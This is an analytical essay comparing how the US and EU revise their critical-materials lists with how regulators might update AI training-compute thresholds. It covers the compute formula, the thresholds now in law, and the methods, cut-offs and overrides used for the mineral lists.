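# What revisions of critical-materials lists teach about updating AI compute thresholds

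## What the lists and the thresholds are

A critical material is a raw material that a government judges important to its economy or security and at risk of supply disruption. The term is "critical mineral" in US law and "critical raw material" in EU law. Cobalt, gallium and graphite are typical examples. The United States, the European Union and China all keep lists of such materials and revise them as mines open and close, industries change what they buy, and trade with supplier countries gets easier or harder.

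Similarly, since 2023 several governments have attached extra duties to AI models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. These thresholds go out of date too. In April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the EU's threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would pass it within months, and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had not committed to a new one. AI law has almost no precedent for revising such a threshold. The materials lists can serve as one because they have been revised several times, with many interested parties trying to influence the result.

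### How a materials list works

The Energy Act of 2020 defines "critical mineral" for the United States, and the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) compiles the list. According to USGS's *What is a critical mineral?*, a mineral must pass three tests: the country's economy or security depends on it, its supply could easily be disrupted, and it is essential for making a product whose absence would do serious harm. The Act excludes fuel minerals, water, and common sand, gravel and stone. A mineral can be important without qualifying. Every industrial economy needs steel, for example, but iron ore, which the United States mines in large quantities, is not on the 2025 list.

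The Act uses words such as "essential" and "vulnerable", which do not settle which minerals qualify, so the agency needs a calculation. A list of this kind rests on a measure, a cut-off (the score at which a material qualifies), a data set, and an override (a legal power to designate a material that the standard method does not select). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Geological Survey's Critical Minerals List* (2026) describes all four for the 2025 list. The measure is the yearly loss to US gross domestic product that the agency expects from disruptions to trade in the mineral, with each disruption weighted by its probability. The cut-off is $2 million. The data cover 84 commodities and come mostly from 2023. The agency used the override to restore arsenic and tellurium, which its draft had dropped, after the Department of Defense asked for them on national security grounds.

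A change in any one of these can move a material on or off the list. Copper did not qualify in the previous assessment, which used data from 2015 to 2018, but qualified in the 2025 one, which used newer data and a different method. Nobody can tell from the outcome alone which change made the difference. The EU's list is built the same way but uses different measures and cut-offs.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

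An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. A developer trains the model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting the parameters to improve its output. This process consists of arithmetic, and each addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law attaches duties to the model or its developer.

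The total is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed.

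There is a short formula for the total, and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, derive it in a few lines. Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. This is the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and it costs about twice as much, or 4N. One token therefore costs 6N operations, and D tokens cost

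C = 6ND

where C is the training compute. N stands for active parameters only. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use just a part of their parameters for any given token, and the rest add nothing to the count.

Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

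The formula leaves out some of the computation in the model's attention layers, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues give 4.06 × 10^25 for a detailed count that includes it, so the formula's estimate is about 6% too low. That error hardly matters when the thresholds in law are a factor of ten apart, though it could matter to a developer whose model is very close to one.

Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time, and the share of top speed that they actually reach. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. Developers usually get 20% to 60% of the top speed. At 40%, Meta's cluster would need about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which fits the two to four months that large training runs usually take. Across 23 models with enough public information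 for both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

There is less agreement on which compute to count than on how to add it up. Developers follow the main training run ("pre-training") with smaller rounds of further training, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples. Heim and Koessler would leave these rounds out because they usually came to around 1% of the pre-training compute and developers repeat them many times on the same model. The EU instead counts cumulative compute, meaning the compute used in all the steps intended to make the model more capable before release. The case for leaving the later rounds out has weakened since 2024, because Erben and colleagues put the share of later training at about 20% for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

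### Why regulators chose compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute to help identify which models count as general-purpose. The Commission considered listing capabilities instead, but concluded that no precise list was feasible because models and their uses vary too much. It concedes that training compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

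A large part of the appeal of compute thresholds is that a developer can calculate C before paying for a training run, because it chooses N and D when planning the run. A capability test, by contrast, needs a model to test. Compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well the model predicts the next token, and models that predict better tend to be more capable in general. Erben and colleagues note that compute gives a fair forecast of average performance across many tasks but a poor one for any particular task. The relationship between compute and capability also shifts over time, as better methods achieve the same capability with less computation.

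Because chips and electricity are expensive, a high threshold also applies to companies that can afford compliance staff and exempts university laboratories and small firms. Outsiders can also partly check a developer's compute figure, since a cloud company knows how much computing it has sold to a customer without seeing the customer's model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, calls thresholds in general "often imperfect but necessary tools", and defenders of compute thresholds commonly hold a similar view.

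### The thresholds now in law

| Instrument | Threshold | What falls above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | General-purpose AI model presumed to pose systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | General-purpose AI model | In use since August 2025; not binding |
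| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier model; heavier duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | As in California | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Models whose developers had to report to the federal government | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |

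Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is nearly four times the EU's upper threshold and a little over a third of the American one. So the same model can be in the EU's most heavily regulated class and in no special class in California.

The 10^25 figure is still current. The duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* records that the AI Act amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 rolled back nothing already in force. The amendment did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the threshold as "currently under review".

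The lower EU figure, 10^23 FLOP, is roughly what developers need, according to the Commission's guidelines, to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large data set. By the formula above, that means about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission treats the figure as indicative and allows exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can be general-purpose.

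The three state laws set the same compute threshold, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out. New York's legislature rewrote its law after first passing it, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* describes the rewrite, signed in March 2026, as a shift from a compute-based threshold to a revenue-based one. That is half right, because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains both. More than 10^26 operations makes a model a frontier model, and revenue above $500 million in the previous year makes its developer a "large frontier developer" with additional obligations. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that both figures match California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*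 (2026) gives the same figures for Illinois.

The units differ slightly. New York counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, and includes fine-tuning and other later training. The EU counts only floating-point operations, but its total also includes those used to generate synthetic data, which is training material that AI models produce.

A bigger difference is that New York makes the number part of the definition, while the EU uses it to create a presumption. In New York, a general-purpose model above 10^26 is a frontier model whatever its capabilities. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer above 10^25 may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and that the Commission may designate a model below 10^25 that does match them. The EU threshold can therefore be overridden, much as the US minerals list can. But the USGS works from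 statistics on a whole economy, while the FLOP count comes from the company that the rule will bind.

### What a designation brings

Designation is the official act of putting a material on a list or a model in a regulated class. Whether anyone wants a designation depends on the consequences it brings.

Producers have good reason to lobby for a listing, and to resist losing one, because listed materials get government support. US federal policy is to facilitate research on critical minerals and their extraction and processing, and Congress has funded a national programme to map where they lie, as the Congressional Research Service notes. In the EU, the larger benefits go to strategic raw materials, the 17 listed materials that matter most for green, digital, defence and aerospace technology. Under the Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024, a company that plans to mine or refine one of these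 can apply for a status that brings the project faster permits and help in finding finance.

A Chinese export-control listing, by contrast, forbids sellers to export the material without a government licence. Getting one takes time, and sellers sometimes lose a customer as a result. The state benefits because officials can grant, delay or refuse licences to put pressure on countries whose factories depend on the material.

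Any provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the basic documentation duties, unless the model is classed as posing systemic risk. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

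New York requires less of developers below the revenue line. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A developer above the line must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. By default, it must also send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from using its models internally. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit by an independent firm from 2028.

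All of this gives developers a reason to stay under the threshold, though some have more reason than others. Crowell & Moring report that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and called it one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country. A company planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 might gain by trimming it to below 10^26, but a company whose models are far above that gains nothing by trimming a run by a few percent.

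## How the United States revises its critical minerals list

The United States has published three critical minerals lists, in 2018, 2022 and 2025. The first followed an executive order of December 2017. Section 7002 of the Energy Act of 2020 then gave the list a statutory basis and specified who decides what goes on it, whom they must consult and how often they must review it. Congress left the formula for choosing minerals to the USGS, which has used a different one for each list.

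### The procedure under the Energy Act

The Secretary of the Interior, acting through the director of the USGS, decides which minerals are on the list. The agency first chooses a method for scoring minerals against the definition in the Act. According to the Federal Register's *2021 Draft List of Critical Minerals* (2021), the Secretary must then publish a description of the draft method, the draft list, and a list of critical minerals recovered as byproducts for public comment.

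The Secretary must also consult the Secretaries of Defense, Commerce, Agriculture and Energy and the US Trade Representative. Congress added the Secretary of Health and Human Services in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Mineral Resources* (2026). The Secretary can ignore most of this advice. But under the override in section 7002(c)(4)(B), the Secretary may designate a mineral that fails the usual criteria only if another federal agency determines that it is "strategic and critical to the defense or national security" of the country.

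The Secretary must review both the list and the method at least every three years. The 2022 list came out on February 24 of that year and its successor on November 7, 2025, more than eight months late. The data behind the 2022 list ended in 2018, so its newest figures were seven years old when it was replaced.

### What changed between the lists

| List | Entries | Entries if counted as in 2018 | Added | Removed |
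|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 35 | 35 | | |
| 2022 | 50 | 32 | Nickel, zinc | Helium, potash, rhenium, strontium, uranium |
| 2025 | 60 | 42 | Boron, copper, lead, metallurgical coal, phosphate, potash, rhenium, silicon, silver, uranium | None |

The list grew from 35 entries in 2018 to 50 in 2022 because of a change in counting. The Interior Department (2018) had listed the rare earth elements as one entry and the platinum-group metals as another. In 2022 the USGS listed 15 rare earths and five platinum-group metals separately, which turned two entries into 20. Under the 2018 grouping, the 2022 list would have had 32 entries, three fewer than before.

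The 2025 list grew by ten entries, each a separate material, and nothing came off. Three of the ten (potash, rhenium and uranium) had been on the 2018 list, but the USGS removed them in the next revision before restoring them in 2025. Helium and strontium are the only minerals that have left the list and stayed off it.

### The 2021 method

For the first list, the USGS combined two measures with a judgement of how important each mineral's uses were. The measures were the concentration of world production in a few countries and US net import reliance, the share of consumption that the country covers with imports after subtracting its exports. *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2021 Review and Revision* (Nassar and Fortier, 2021) documented a method that replaced the judgement with a calculation.

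The new score had three components. Disruption potential measured how concentrated foreign production was, with more weight on countries that might be unable or unwilling to sell to the United States. Trade exposure was net import reliance again. Economic vulnerability measured how much the industries that used the mineral contributed to the economy and how large their operating surpluses were. The USGS combined these into one supply-risk score, weighted the years 2015 to 2018 so that the latest counted most, and set the cut-off at 0.40.

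A mineral could be left off the list even if the United States imported nearly all of it. Mining Weekly's *US adds nickel, zinc to draft critical minerals list, drops potash* quotes the agency's explanation that potash, rhenium and strontium had "very high trade exposure, but low disruption potential". Potash, a fertiliser ingredient, comes mostly from Canada, and the agency thought the supply was unlikely to be interrupted.

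The USGS could score only 54 of the 66 minerals it considered, so it judged the others qualitatively. It also listed any mineral whose domestic supply chain had a single point of failure, meaning a stage with only one US producer, even if the mineral scored below the cut-off. Nickel ranked 41st and copper 42nd, both below the cut-off, but nickel made the list because it had a single point of failure.

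The USGS made no changes to its draft list in response to public comments. Its *2022 Final List of Critical Minerals* (2022) reports 1,073 comments. Of the requests in them, 991 supported leaving uranium off, nearly all in copies of a form letter, and 91 asked for the inclusion of particular minerals such as copper, phosphate, silver, potash and uranium. The Michigan Potash & Salt Company argued that dropping potash would threaten the country's food security, according to Mining Journal's *US critical minerals comment deadline looms*. The USGS said that commenters had explained why their minerals were important but had not found an error in the data or a single point of failure that the agency had missed.

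This demanding standard protected the list from lobbying, because a campaign of any size had no effect unless it included a correction. The standard also made the list only as good as the method, and commenters who objected to the method itself were told to wait for the next one.

### The 2025 method

*Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (Nassar, Pineault and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 0-to-1 indicators with a four-step model that estimates losses in dollars.

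The model first simulates a one-year halt in US net imports of each mineral from each country that produces it. This gives more than 1,200 scenarios for 84 commodities, some of which are forms of the same mineral, such as mined and refined copper.

Next, the model estimates what happens to the price. Let NI be the amount that the United States was buying from the country, and R the amount that the rest of the world produces. The market loses the share

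n = NI / (R + NI)

and the price rises from P to a new level P′ at which the remaining supply matches demand:

(P′/P)^s − n = (P′/P)^d

Here s and d are the elasticities of supply and demand, which measure how strongly producers and buyers respond to a change in price. Buyers purchase less as the price rises, so d is negative. Producers elsewhere can expand only as far as their spare capacity allows. In the model, for example, if Russia stopped selling palladium, the price would rise by 24% and the available quantity would fall by about 5%.

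The third step feeds the shortage into tables that record what 402 US industries buy from and sell to one another. The model computes the pattern of output closest to the old one that uses no more of the mineral than is left. The result is a loss of gross domestic product, L. The model subtracts from this loss what domestic mines and smelters gain when prices rise.

Finally, the model multiplies each loss by the probability p that the country will actually restrict exports, and adds up the scenarios:

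score = Σ (p × L)

A halt in refined copper sales from Chile would cost the US economy $878 million. The probability of this is about 3.5%, so it adds $31 million to the expected cost of a disruption in copper supply. A halt in sales from Canada adds another $20 million, and the remaining countries bring the total to $56 million.

The rankings depend heavily on the probability assigned to each trade disruption. Nassar and colleagues set 17 of these probabilities to 100% because China had already restricted or banned those exports to the United States. The rest come mostly from machine-learning models trained on past trade barriers, and a few look strange. Canada gets about 11% for several minerals while Russia gets about 4%, because Canada introduced restrictions on minerals in eight different years between 1989 and 2023 and Russia in six. A South African halt in rhodium sales would cost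 over $64 billion, by far the largest loss the study mentions, but at a probability of 3.9% it counts for just under $2.5 billion. Samarium, a rare earth used in missiles and navigation equipment, scores higher, at $4.5 billion, because China's restrictions have a probability of 100%. It now ranks first, up from 33rd in 2021.

A mineral that doesn't qualify on its score can still make the list if it has only one domestic producer. Only zirconium qualified this way in 2025. Cesium, rubidium and scandium stayed on the list without a score because there was too little data to calculate one.

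### Where the $2 million cut-off comes from

The 2025 cut-off comes from a statistical technique, not from the Act or any estimate of how much loss the country could tolerate. Nassar and colleagues used Jenks natural breaks, which sorts numbers into classes so that those within a class are close together and the classes are far apart. It produced five classes, with boundaries at about $60,000, $2 million, $22 million and $206 million. They put the cut-off at $2 million, the bottom of the middle class. They reasoned that the next boundary up would exclude minerals with expected losses in the tens of millions, while the next one down would admit minerals whose risks are too small for policymakers to act on.

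The choice of cut-off has large effects. At $22 million, rhenium ($12 million) and lead ($7 million) would have failed on their scores, and so would lithium ($14 million), which most electric-car batteries need. At $100 million, copper, silver and cobalt would have failed too. Nassar and colleagues say policymakers could choose either figure, depending on how much risk they accept. They also point out that europium and ytterbium, at $3.5 million and $2.6 million, may not be worth the cost of protecting.

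Because the USGS draws the boundary from the data, nobody can accuse it of picking a number to let a favoured mineral in, and it can redraw the boundary when the data change. However, natural breaks show only where the scores cluster, not where harm becomes serious. A compute threshold placed at a gap between groups of existing models would have the same strength and weakness.

### From a draft of 54 to a final list of 60

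The USGS released its new method and the draft list together in August 2025 and gave the public 30 days to comment. In 2021 it had published its method six months before the draft list. Commenters therefore had much less time to study the 2025 model, which was more complicated.

The draft had 54 entries. Based on the model, USGS had recommended adding potash, silicon, copper, silver, rhenium and lead, and removing arsenic and tellurium. The Secretary then received 163 comments supporting or opposing 62 minerals, while also consulting the other departments. USGS's *Final 2025 List of Critical Minerals* (2025) explains the six differences between the draft and the final list.

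The USGS added boron after commenters described the supply chain of ferroboron, a boron alloy used in steelmaking. The agency did not have the data to model that supply chain, but it noted that China controls 70% to 80% of the ferroboron market, about the same share as for silicon, titanium and chromium alloys. Those alloys had all passed, so the agency listed boron by analogy. The comments were close to the kind it had asked for in 2022, since they filled a gap in the evidence.

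The other five came through the override. Arsenic and tellurium returned at the Department of Defense's request. The Department of Energy asked for metallurgical coal, which steelmakers use, and uranium. The Department of Agriculture asked for phosphate because fertiliser depends on it. Arsenic had scored just below the cut-off, phosphate about $1 million and tellurium close to zero. The model had not covered coal or uranium.

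The case for an override is strong in principle. Nassar and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out military consequences beyond the economic loss, and they say these can be considered in consultation with other departments. Andrea Travnicek, the Interior Department's assistant secretary for water and science, defended the final list on similar grounds. OK Energy Today's *Interior Department releases 2025 List of Critical Minerals* (2025) quotes Travnicek as saying that the Energy Act directs the department to draw on expertise from the public and other agencies.

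But the override requires much less evidence than the model. The USGS published equations, data and a score for every mineral it modelled, while the departments gave their reasons in three sentences of the final notice. Food security also doesn't clearly fall under "defense or national security", the phrase in the Act.

### Coal and uranium

The requirement for another agency's determination is a check on the Secretary that works best when the other agency decides independently. For coal and uranium, the president had issued orders first. Executive Order 14154, signed on January 20, 2025, directed the Interior Department to have the USGS consider updating the list, including by adding uranium. Executive Order 14261 of April 8 directed the department to determine whether metallurgical coal met the criteria and, if so, to add it. The same order gave the Department of Energy a parallel instruction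 for its own list of critical materials, to which it added metallurgical coal on May 22.

Neither material was on the draft list released in August. *Department of the Interior releases draft 2025 List of Critical Minerals* specifically invited comments on both, and Webb (2025), in *US adds copper, silver and potash to draft list of critical minerals*, took this as a signal that they might appear in the final version. In the autumn the Department of Energy recommended adding them, and the Secretary agreed.

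The Act's exclusion of fuel minerals was also a legal obstacle to listing both materials. In 2022 the USGS used it to keep uranium off the list, citing a 1970 law that counts uranium as a mineral fuel. It added that uranium would be excluded even without that law because the country uses so much of it as fuel in power stations. Supporters of metallurgical coal can answer that steelmaking is not a fuel use. The listing of uranium is harder to justify, because the Department of Energy's reasons for including the two materials were steel production, energy and defence, and energy is the use that had disqualified uranium three years earlier. The USGS described the override as a power to set aside the Act's criteria for designation, but did not explain why that power also covers the separate exclusion of fuels.

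The uranium and coal cases show that a president who wants a material on the list can get it there without changing the method, by directing the departments on both sides of the consultation. Anyone writing an override into an AI law has to consider the same possibility. Uranium and coal may still be important, and the Department of Energy might have made the same decision without the orders.

### Copper

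Copper took longer to reach the list and did not depend on the override. After the 2022 list left it out, the Copper Development Association, an industry group, commissioned a consultant to rerun the USGS formula with newer data. The new score was above 0.40. A bipartisan group of senators, representatives and governors then asked the Interior Department to add copper without waiting for the next review.

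The USGS refused to add copper to the list. The Copper Development Association's *Copper Is Critical* quotes and answers each of the agency's reasons. The agency wrote that domestic production, recycling and trade with reliable partners all reduce the risk to copper supplies. The industry had stressed that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran produce more than half of the world's refined copper. The agency called this "not directly relevant" because the United States buys its refined copper mainly from Chile, Canada and Mexico. It attributed the high imports of 2021 to a rebound from the pandemic. It also objected that the consultant had updated a single mineral, whereas the USGS updates all of them together to capture changes across markets.

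The association replied that the agency was defending its decision with factors that its method did not include. This was partly right. The 2021 score measured where the world produces a mineral and how willing those countries are to sell to the United States. It did not measure where the United States buys the mineral, so the reliability of Chile and Canada as suppliers could not offset China's share. The association overstated its case on domestic production and recycling, because both reduce net imports and therefore affect the score through trade exposure. The association itself had complained that the agency counted scrap wrongly and so put import reliance in 2022 at 41% instead of 48%.

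The association also had a fair reply to the point about updating everything together. If each mineral has its own score and the cut-off is fixed at 0.40, new data on zinc cannot change the result for copper. It asked whether the cut-off was a "moving target" that would shift once the USGS had all the new scores. The USGS later replaced the whole scale.

Even so, a better argument for refusing is one the association doesn't quote. Industries pay for a recalculation when they expect a mineral's risk score to rise, but nobody pays for one when a mineral has become safer. If the USGS accepted such requests between reviews, it would add minerals early and remove them late, and the list would grow for reasons unrelated to risk. A regulator who adjusted a compute threshold whenever a developer produced new figures would have the same problem in the other direction, since developers want the threshold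 to rise.

The Department of Energy put copper on its own list in 2023 because its assessment used projected demand for 2025 to 2035. The EU also included copper, although its score was below the cut-off. The USGS relied on past data, and its refusal to add copper delayed the listing until November 2025. Copper then scored 28 times the USGS cut-off of $2 million. The new model accounts for reliable partners by assigning a low probability to Chile stopping sales. Copper still passed because the cut-off is low and industries that use copper would pay much higher prices if those sales stopped. Mined copper alone would have failed, since the United States exports more ore and concentrate than it imports.

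### Potash and phosphate

Potash is the clearest example of how the choice of method affects the list. In 2021 the USGS treated US dependence on Canada for potash as a reason to leave it off. In 2025 the USGS ranked potash 13th of 84 commodities because of the same dependence, placing it in the highest risk class with an expected loss of $287 million. Canada supplied about 90% of US net imports in 2023, and a halt in that supply would cost the US economy about $2.5 billion.

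Potash qualifies because the scale changed. Under the old formula, a low risk of disruption pulled down the whole score. With a cut-off of $2 million in expected losses, a small chance of a very large loss is enough. The model gives a Canadian restriction an 11% probability, but Nassar and colleagues found that potash would still score about $41 million if that probability were ten times lower.

Members of Congress had tried to list the two fertiliser minerals, potash and phosphate, by law. In *If Every Mineral Is Critical Then None Are*, an article for the Breakthrough Institute, an energy and environment research group, Cook and Wang describe these bills as an attempt to force both minerals onto the list. Neither mineral ended up needing its own act. Potash qualified on its score, and phosphate, which no version of the method has ever selected, was added through the Department of Agriculture.

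The Critical Mineral Consistency Act of 2025 would automatically make everything on the Department of Energy's list a critical mineral. The law already requires the Department of Energy's list to include whatever the Interior Department designates. If the bill passed, each department could add to the other's list, and a material would need to meet only the more lenient department's criteria. Had this rule been in force, copper would have become a critical mineral two years earlier than it did. The bill would also add electrical steel, a manufactured product that the USGS has never assessed.

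### Whether the list has grown too long

Cook and Wang wrote before the 2025 draft, and their objection applies even more to the final version. They argue that a listing has become a shortcut to faster permits, finance and geological data, so every industry wants one, and each addition takes money and officials' time away from the minerals at greatest risk. They cite a federal tax credit, with its own list of minerals, that pays producers 10% of their costs. Adding coal to it would cost over $1 billion a year. They also cite a proposed fund to protect mines from price crashes, which would need about $1.3 billion to cover just eight minerals for one year. They think the list should shrink over time, because removing a mineral means the country has secured its supply.

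These are estimates of the harm a longer list could do. Cook and Wang give no example of a rare earth project that lost its funding or its place in the queue to a potash mine, so the harm is plausible but unproven. The 2025 method offers a partial remedy because it ranks the minerals by expected loss in dollars, and samarium's is more than a thousand times europium's. But both minerals have the same legal status, so officials can choose whether to use the ranking.

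Tellurium is a good test of the idea that minerals should leave the list once their supply is safe. In 2021 the United States imported more than 95% of the tellurium it used. A copper producer in Utah then began to recover it from its own operations, and by 2023 the country was a net exporter. Removal was recommended based on the model, the outcome Cook and Wang hope for, but the Department of Defense had tellurium restored. The department may well have been right, because the Utah tellurium still has to be refined abroad, and the supply could stop if the producer changed its plans. But tellurium is the clearest success on the list, so if it cannot be removed, other minerals seem unlikely to come off.

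The USGS has defended its methods in similar terms both times. In 2022 it concluded that the comments it received identified no technical flaw, and in 2025 it called the new method "a valid basis" for the list. Nassar and colleagues make the more substantial argument that the two methods select largely the same minerals, even though the 2025 model uses none of the indicators from 2021. Only two of the 50 minerals on the 2022 list failed under the new method. This is evidence that the core of the list does not depend on one formula. The evidence is weaker for minerals near the cutoff, which are the ones people lobby over, and it does not extend to the order of the ranking, which changed a great deal.

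The model's designers list several gaps in it. It does not simulate two countries halting sales at once, although Russia and South Africa together dominate palladium. It assumes that a disruption lasts one year and that manufacturers absorb every price increase. It also assumes that China can stop other countries from reselling its minerals to the United States, although antimony traders are reportedly already getting around such restrictions.

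### How often the list will change from now on

In the final notice of 2025, the USGS promises updates "not less than biannually", which literally means twice a year, though it may have meant every two years. Elsewhere in the notice, it refers to revising the list as needed. The Interior Department had also asked for comments on updating the technical work annually. Each of these intervals would be shorter than the three years in the Act, and the agency missed even that deadline last time.

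The technical work got a new edition in 2026, but the scores stayed the same. *Version History for U.S. Geological Survey Open-File Report 2025-1047* dates the edition to April 10 and lists the changes: updated references and six appendices with the data, assumptions and details of the computer code. The appendices should make it easier for outsiders to rerun the model before the next review, as the copper industry did with the last one.

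The USGS is also behind on its forecasts. The Energy Act required it to publish an annual outlook for critical minerals over one, five and ten years, but by November 2025 it had produced only a partial one, covering seven critical minerals and helium. A full outlook would have given the agency a way to anticipate cases like copper.

With frequent updates, minerals close to the cut-off can drop off the list and return as the data fluctuate. Lead and rhenium were just below the cut-off in 2021 and just above it in 2025. A company planning a mine over ten years gains little from a listing that may last only two years. Nassar and colleagues suggest that the Secretary could keep a mineral on the list when it first falls below the cut-off, and remove it only if the next review gives the same result.

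## How the European Union revises its critical raw materials list

The European Commission published its first list of critical raw materials in 2011 and revised it in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023. Officials used the early lists to set priorities for trade talks and research funding. In 2024 the Critical Raw Materials Act wrote the list into law and added a shorter list of strategic raw materials. The Commission has made only one major revision to its method, in 2017. The USGS has changed its method more often, so the growth of the Commission's list is easier to explain.

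The counts below come from the Commission's latest assessment, *Study on the Critical Raw Materials for the EU 2023* (Grohol and Veeh, 2023).

| List | Materials screened | Screened, counting each group once | Entries on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 41 | 41 | 14 |
| 2014 | 54 | 54 | 20 |
| 2017 | 78 | 61 | 27 |
| 2020 | 83 | 66 | 30 |
| 2023 | 87 | 70 | 34 |

The 87 candidates include 15 rare earths and five platinum-group metals counted individually, though these make up only three entries on the list. Counting each group once, as the Commission did in 2011 and 2014, gives 70 candidates. Nearly half of the candidates made the list in 2023, up from a third in 2011.

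### Economic importance

A material qualifies if it reaches two cut-offs, 2.8 for economic importance and 1.0 for supply risk, after rounding to one decimal place. Economic importance measures the size of the industries that use the material:

EI = 10 × SI × Σ (A × Q) / Qmax

A is the share of the material that goes to an industry, and Q is the value that industry adds to the EU economy. Qmax is the €204.2 billion added by machinery, the largest manufacturing industry. SI is a substitution index that equals 1 if nothing can replace the material and falls as good substitutes become available.

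Arsenic shows how this works. Makers of basic metals use 74% of it, makers of glass and similar products 18%, chemical companies 7% and electronics companies 1%. The average value added of these industries, weighted by their shares, is €69.5 billion. Arsenic's substitution index is 0.86, so

EI = 10 × 0.86 × 69.5 / 204.2 ≈ 2.9

Arsenic's score for economic importance is now just above the cut-off, so it is listed as critical. In 2020 it scored 2.6 and missed the list, although its supply risk was already high enough. Grohol and Veeh attribute the increase to value added, which had grown faster in the metal and glass industries that use arsenic than in other manufacturing. A material's score can therefore change because of industries that never use it, even though the cut-off is fixed.

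### Supply risk

The supply-risk score starts with how concentrated the supplier countries are. The Commission squares each country's share of supply, S, multiplies it by a governance score, G, and a trade factor, t, and adds up the results:

H = Σ (S² × G × t)

G comes from the World Bank's governance indicators, rescaled so that 10 is worst. Norway gets 1.43, China 5.68 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo 8.22. The trade factor is 0.8 for EU countries, 1.0 for most others, and a little higher for some countries that restrict exports.

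The Commission calculates H once for world production and once for the countries that actually supply the EU. It then combines the two:

SR = [H(world) × IR/2 + H(EU) × (1 − IR/2)] × (1 − R) × SI

IR is net import reliance, R is the share of demand that recycled scrap covers, and SI is a second substitution index. World production and the EU's own suppliers count equally if the EU imports all of a material, and only its own suppliers count if it imports none.

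Take magnesium, which manufacturers use in light alloys for cars. China produces 91% of the world's supply and 97% of the EU's. The other countries' shares are so small that they add almost nothing once squared. With a trade factor of 1.0,

H(world) = 0.91² × 5.68 ≈ 4.70

H(EU) = 0.97² × 5.68 ≈ 5.34

The EU imports all of its magnesium, recycling covers 13% of demand, and the substitution index is 0.94. This gives

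SR = (4.70 + 5.34) / 2 × 0.87 × 0.94 ≈ 4.1

which matches the published score and is four times the cut-off.

Under the formula, if the EU imports all of a material and nobody can recycle or replace it, a single supplier with China's governance score reaches the cut-off of 1.0 with 42% of the market. A supplier with Norway's score would need 84%.

Few materials are close enough to either threshold for a small change to affect the list. Raising the economic importance threshold from 2.8 to 3.0 would remove only arsenic and helium. Raising the supply risk threshold from 1.0 to 1.1 would remove only coking coal and phosphate rock, and lowering it to 0.9 would add tin and natural rubber.

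For those few materials, a judgement about the inputs can decide whether they are listed. Natural rubber left the list in 2023 after the Commission revised the material's recycling rate from 1% to 5% and its substitution index from 0.99 to 0.90. These two revisions alone lower the score by about 13%, enough to take it from 1.0 to 0.9. The EU still imports all of its natural rubber, and Grohol and Veeh point out that the method ignores the possibility that producer countries will form a cartel.

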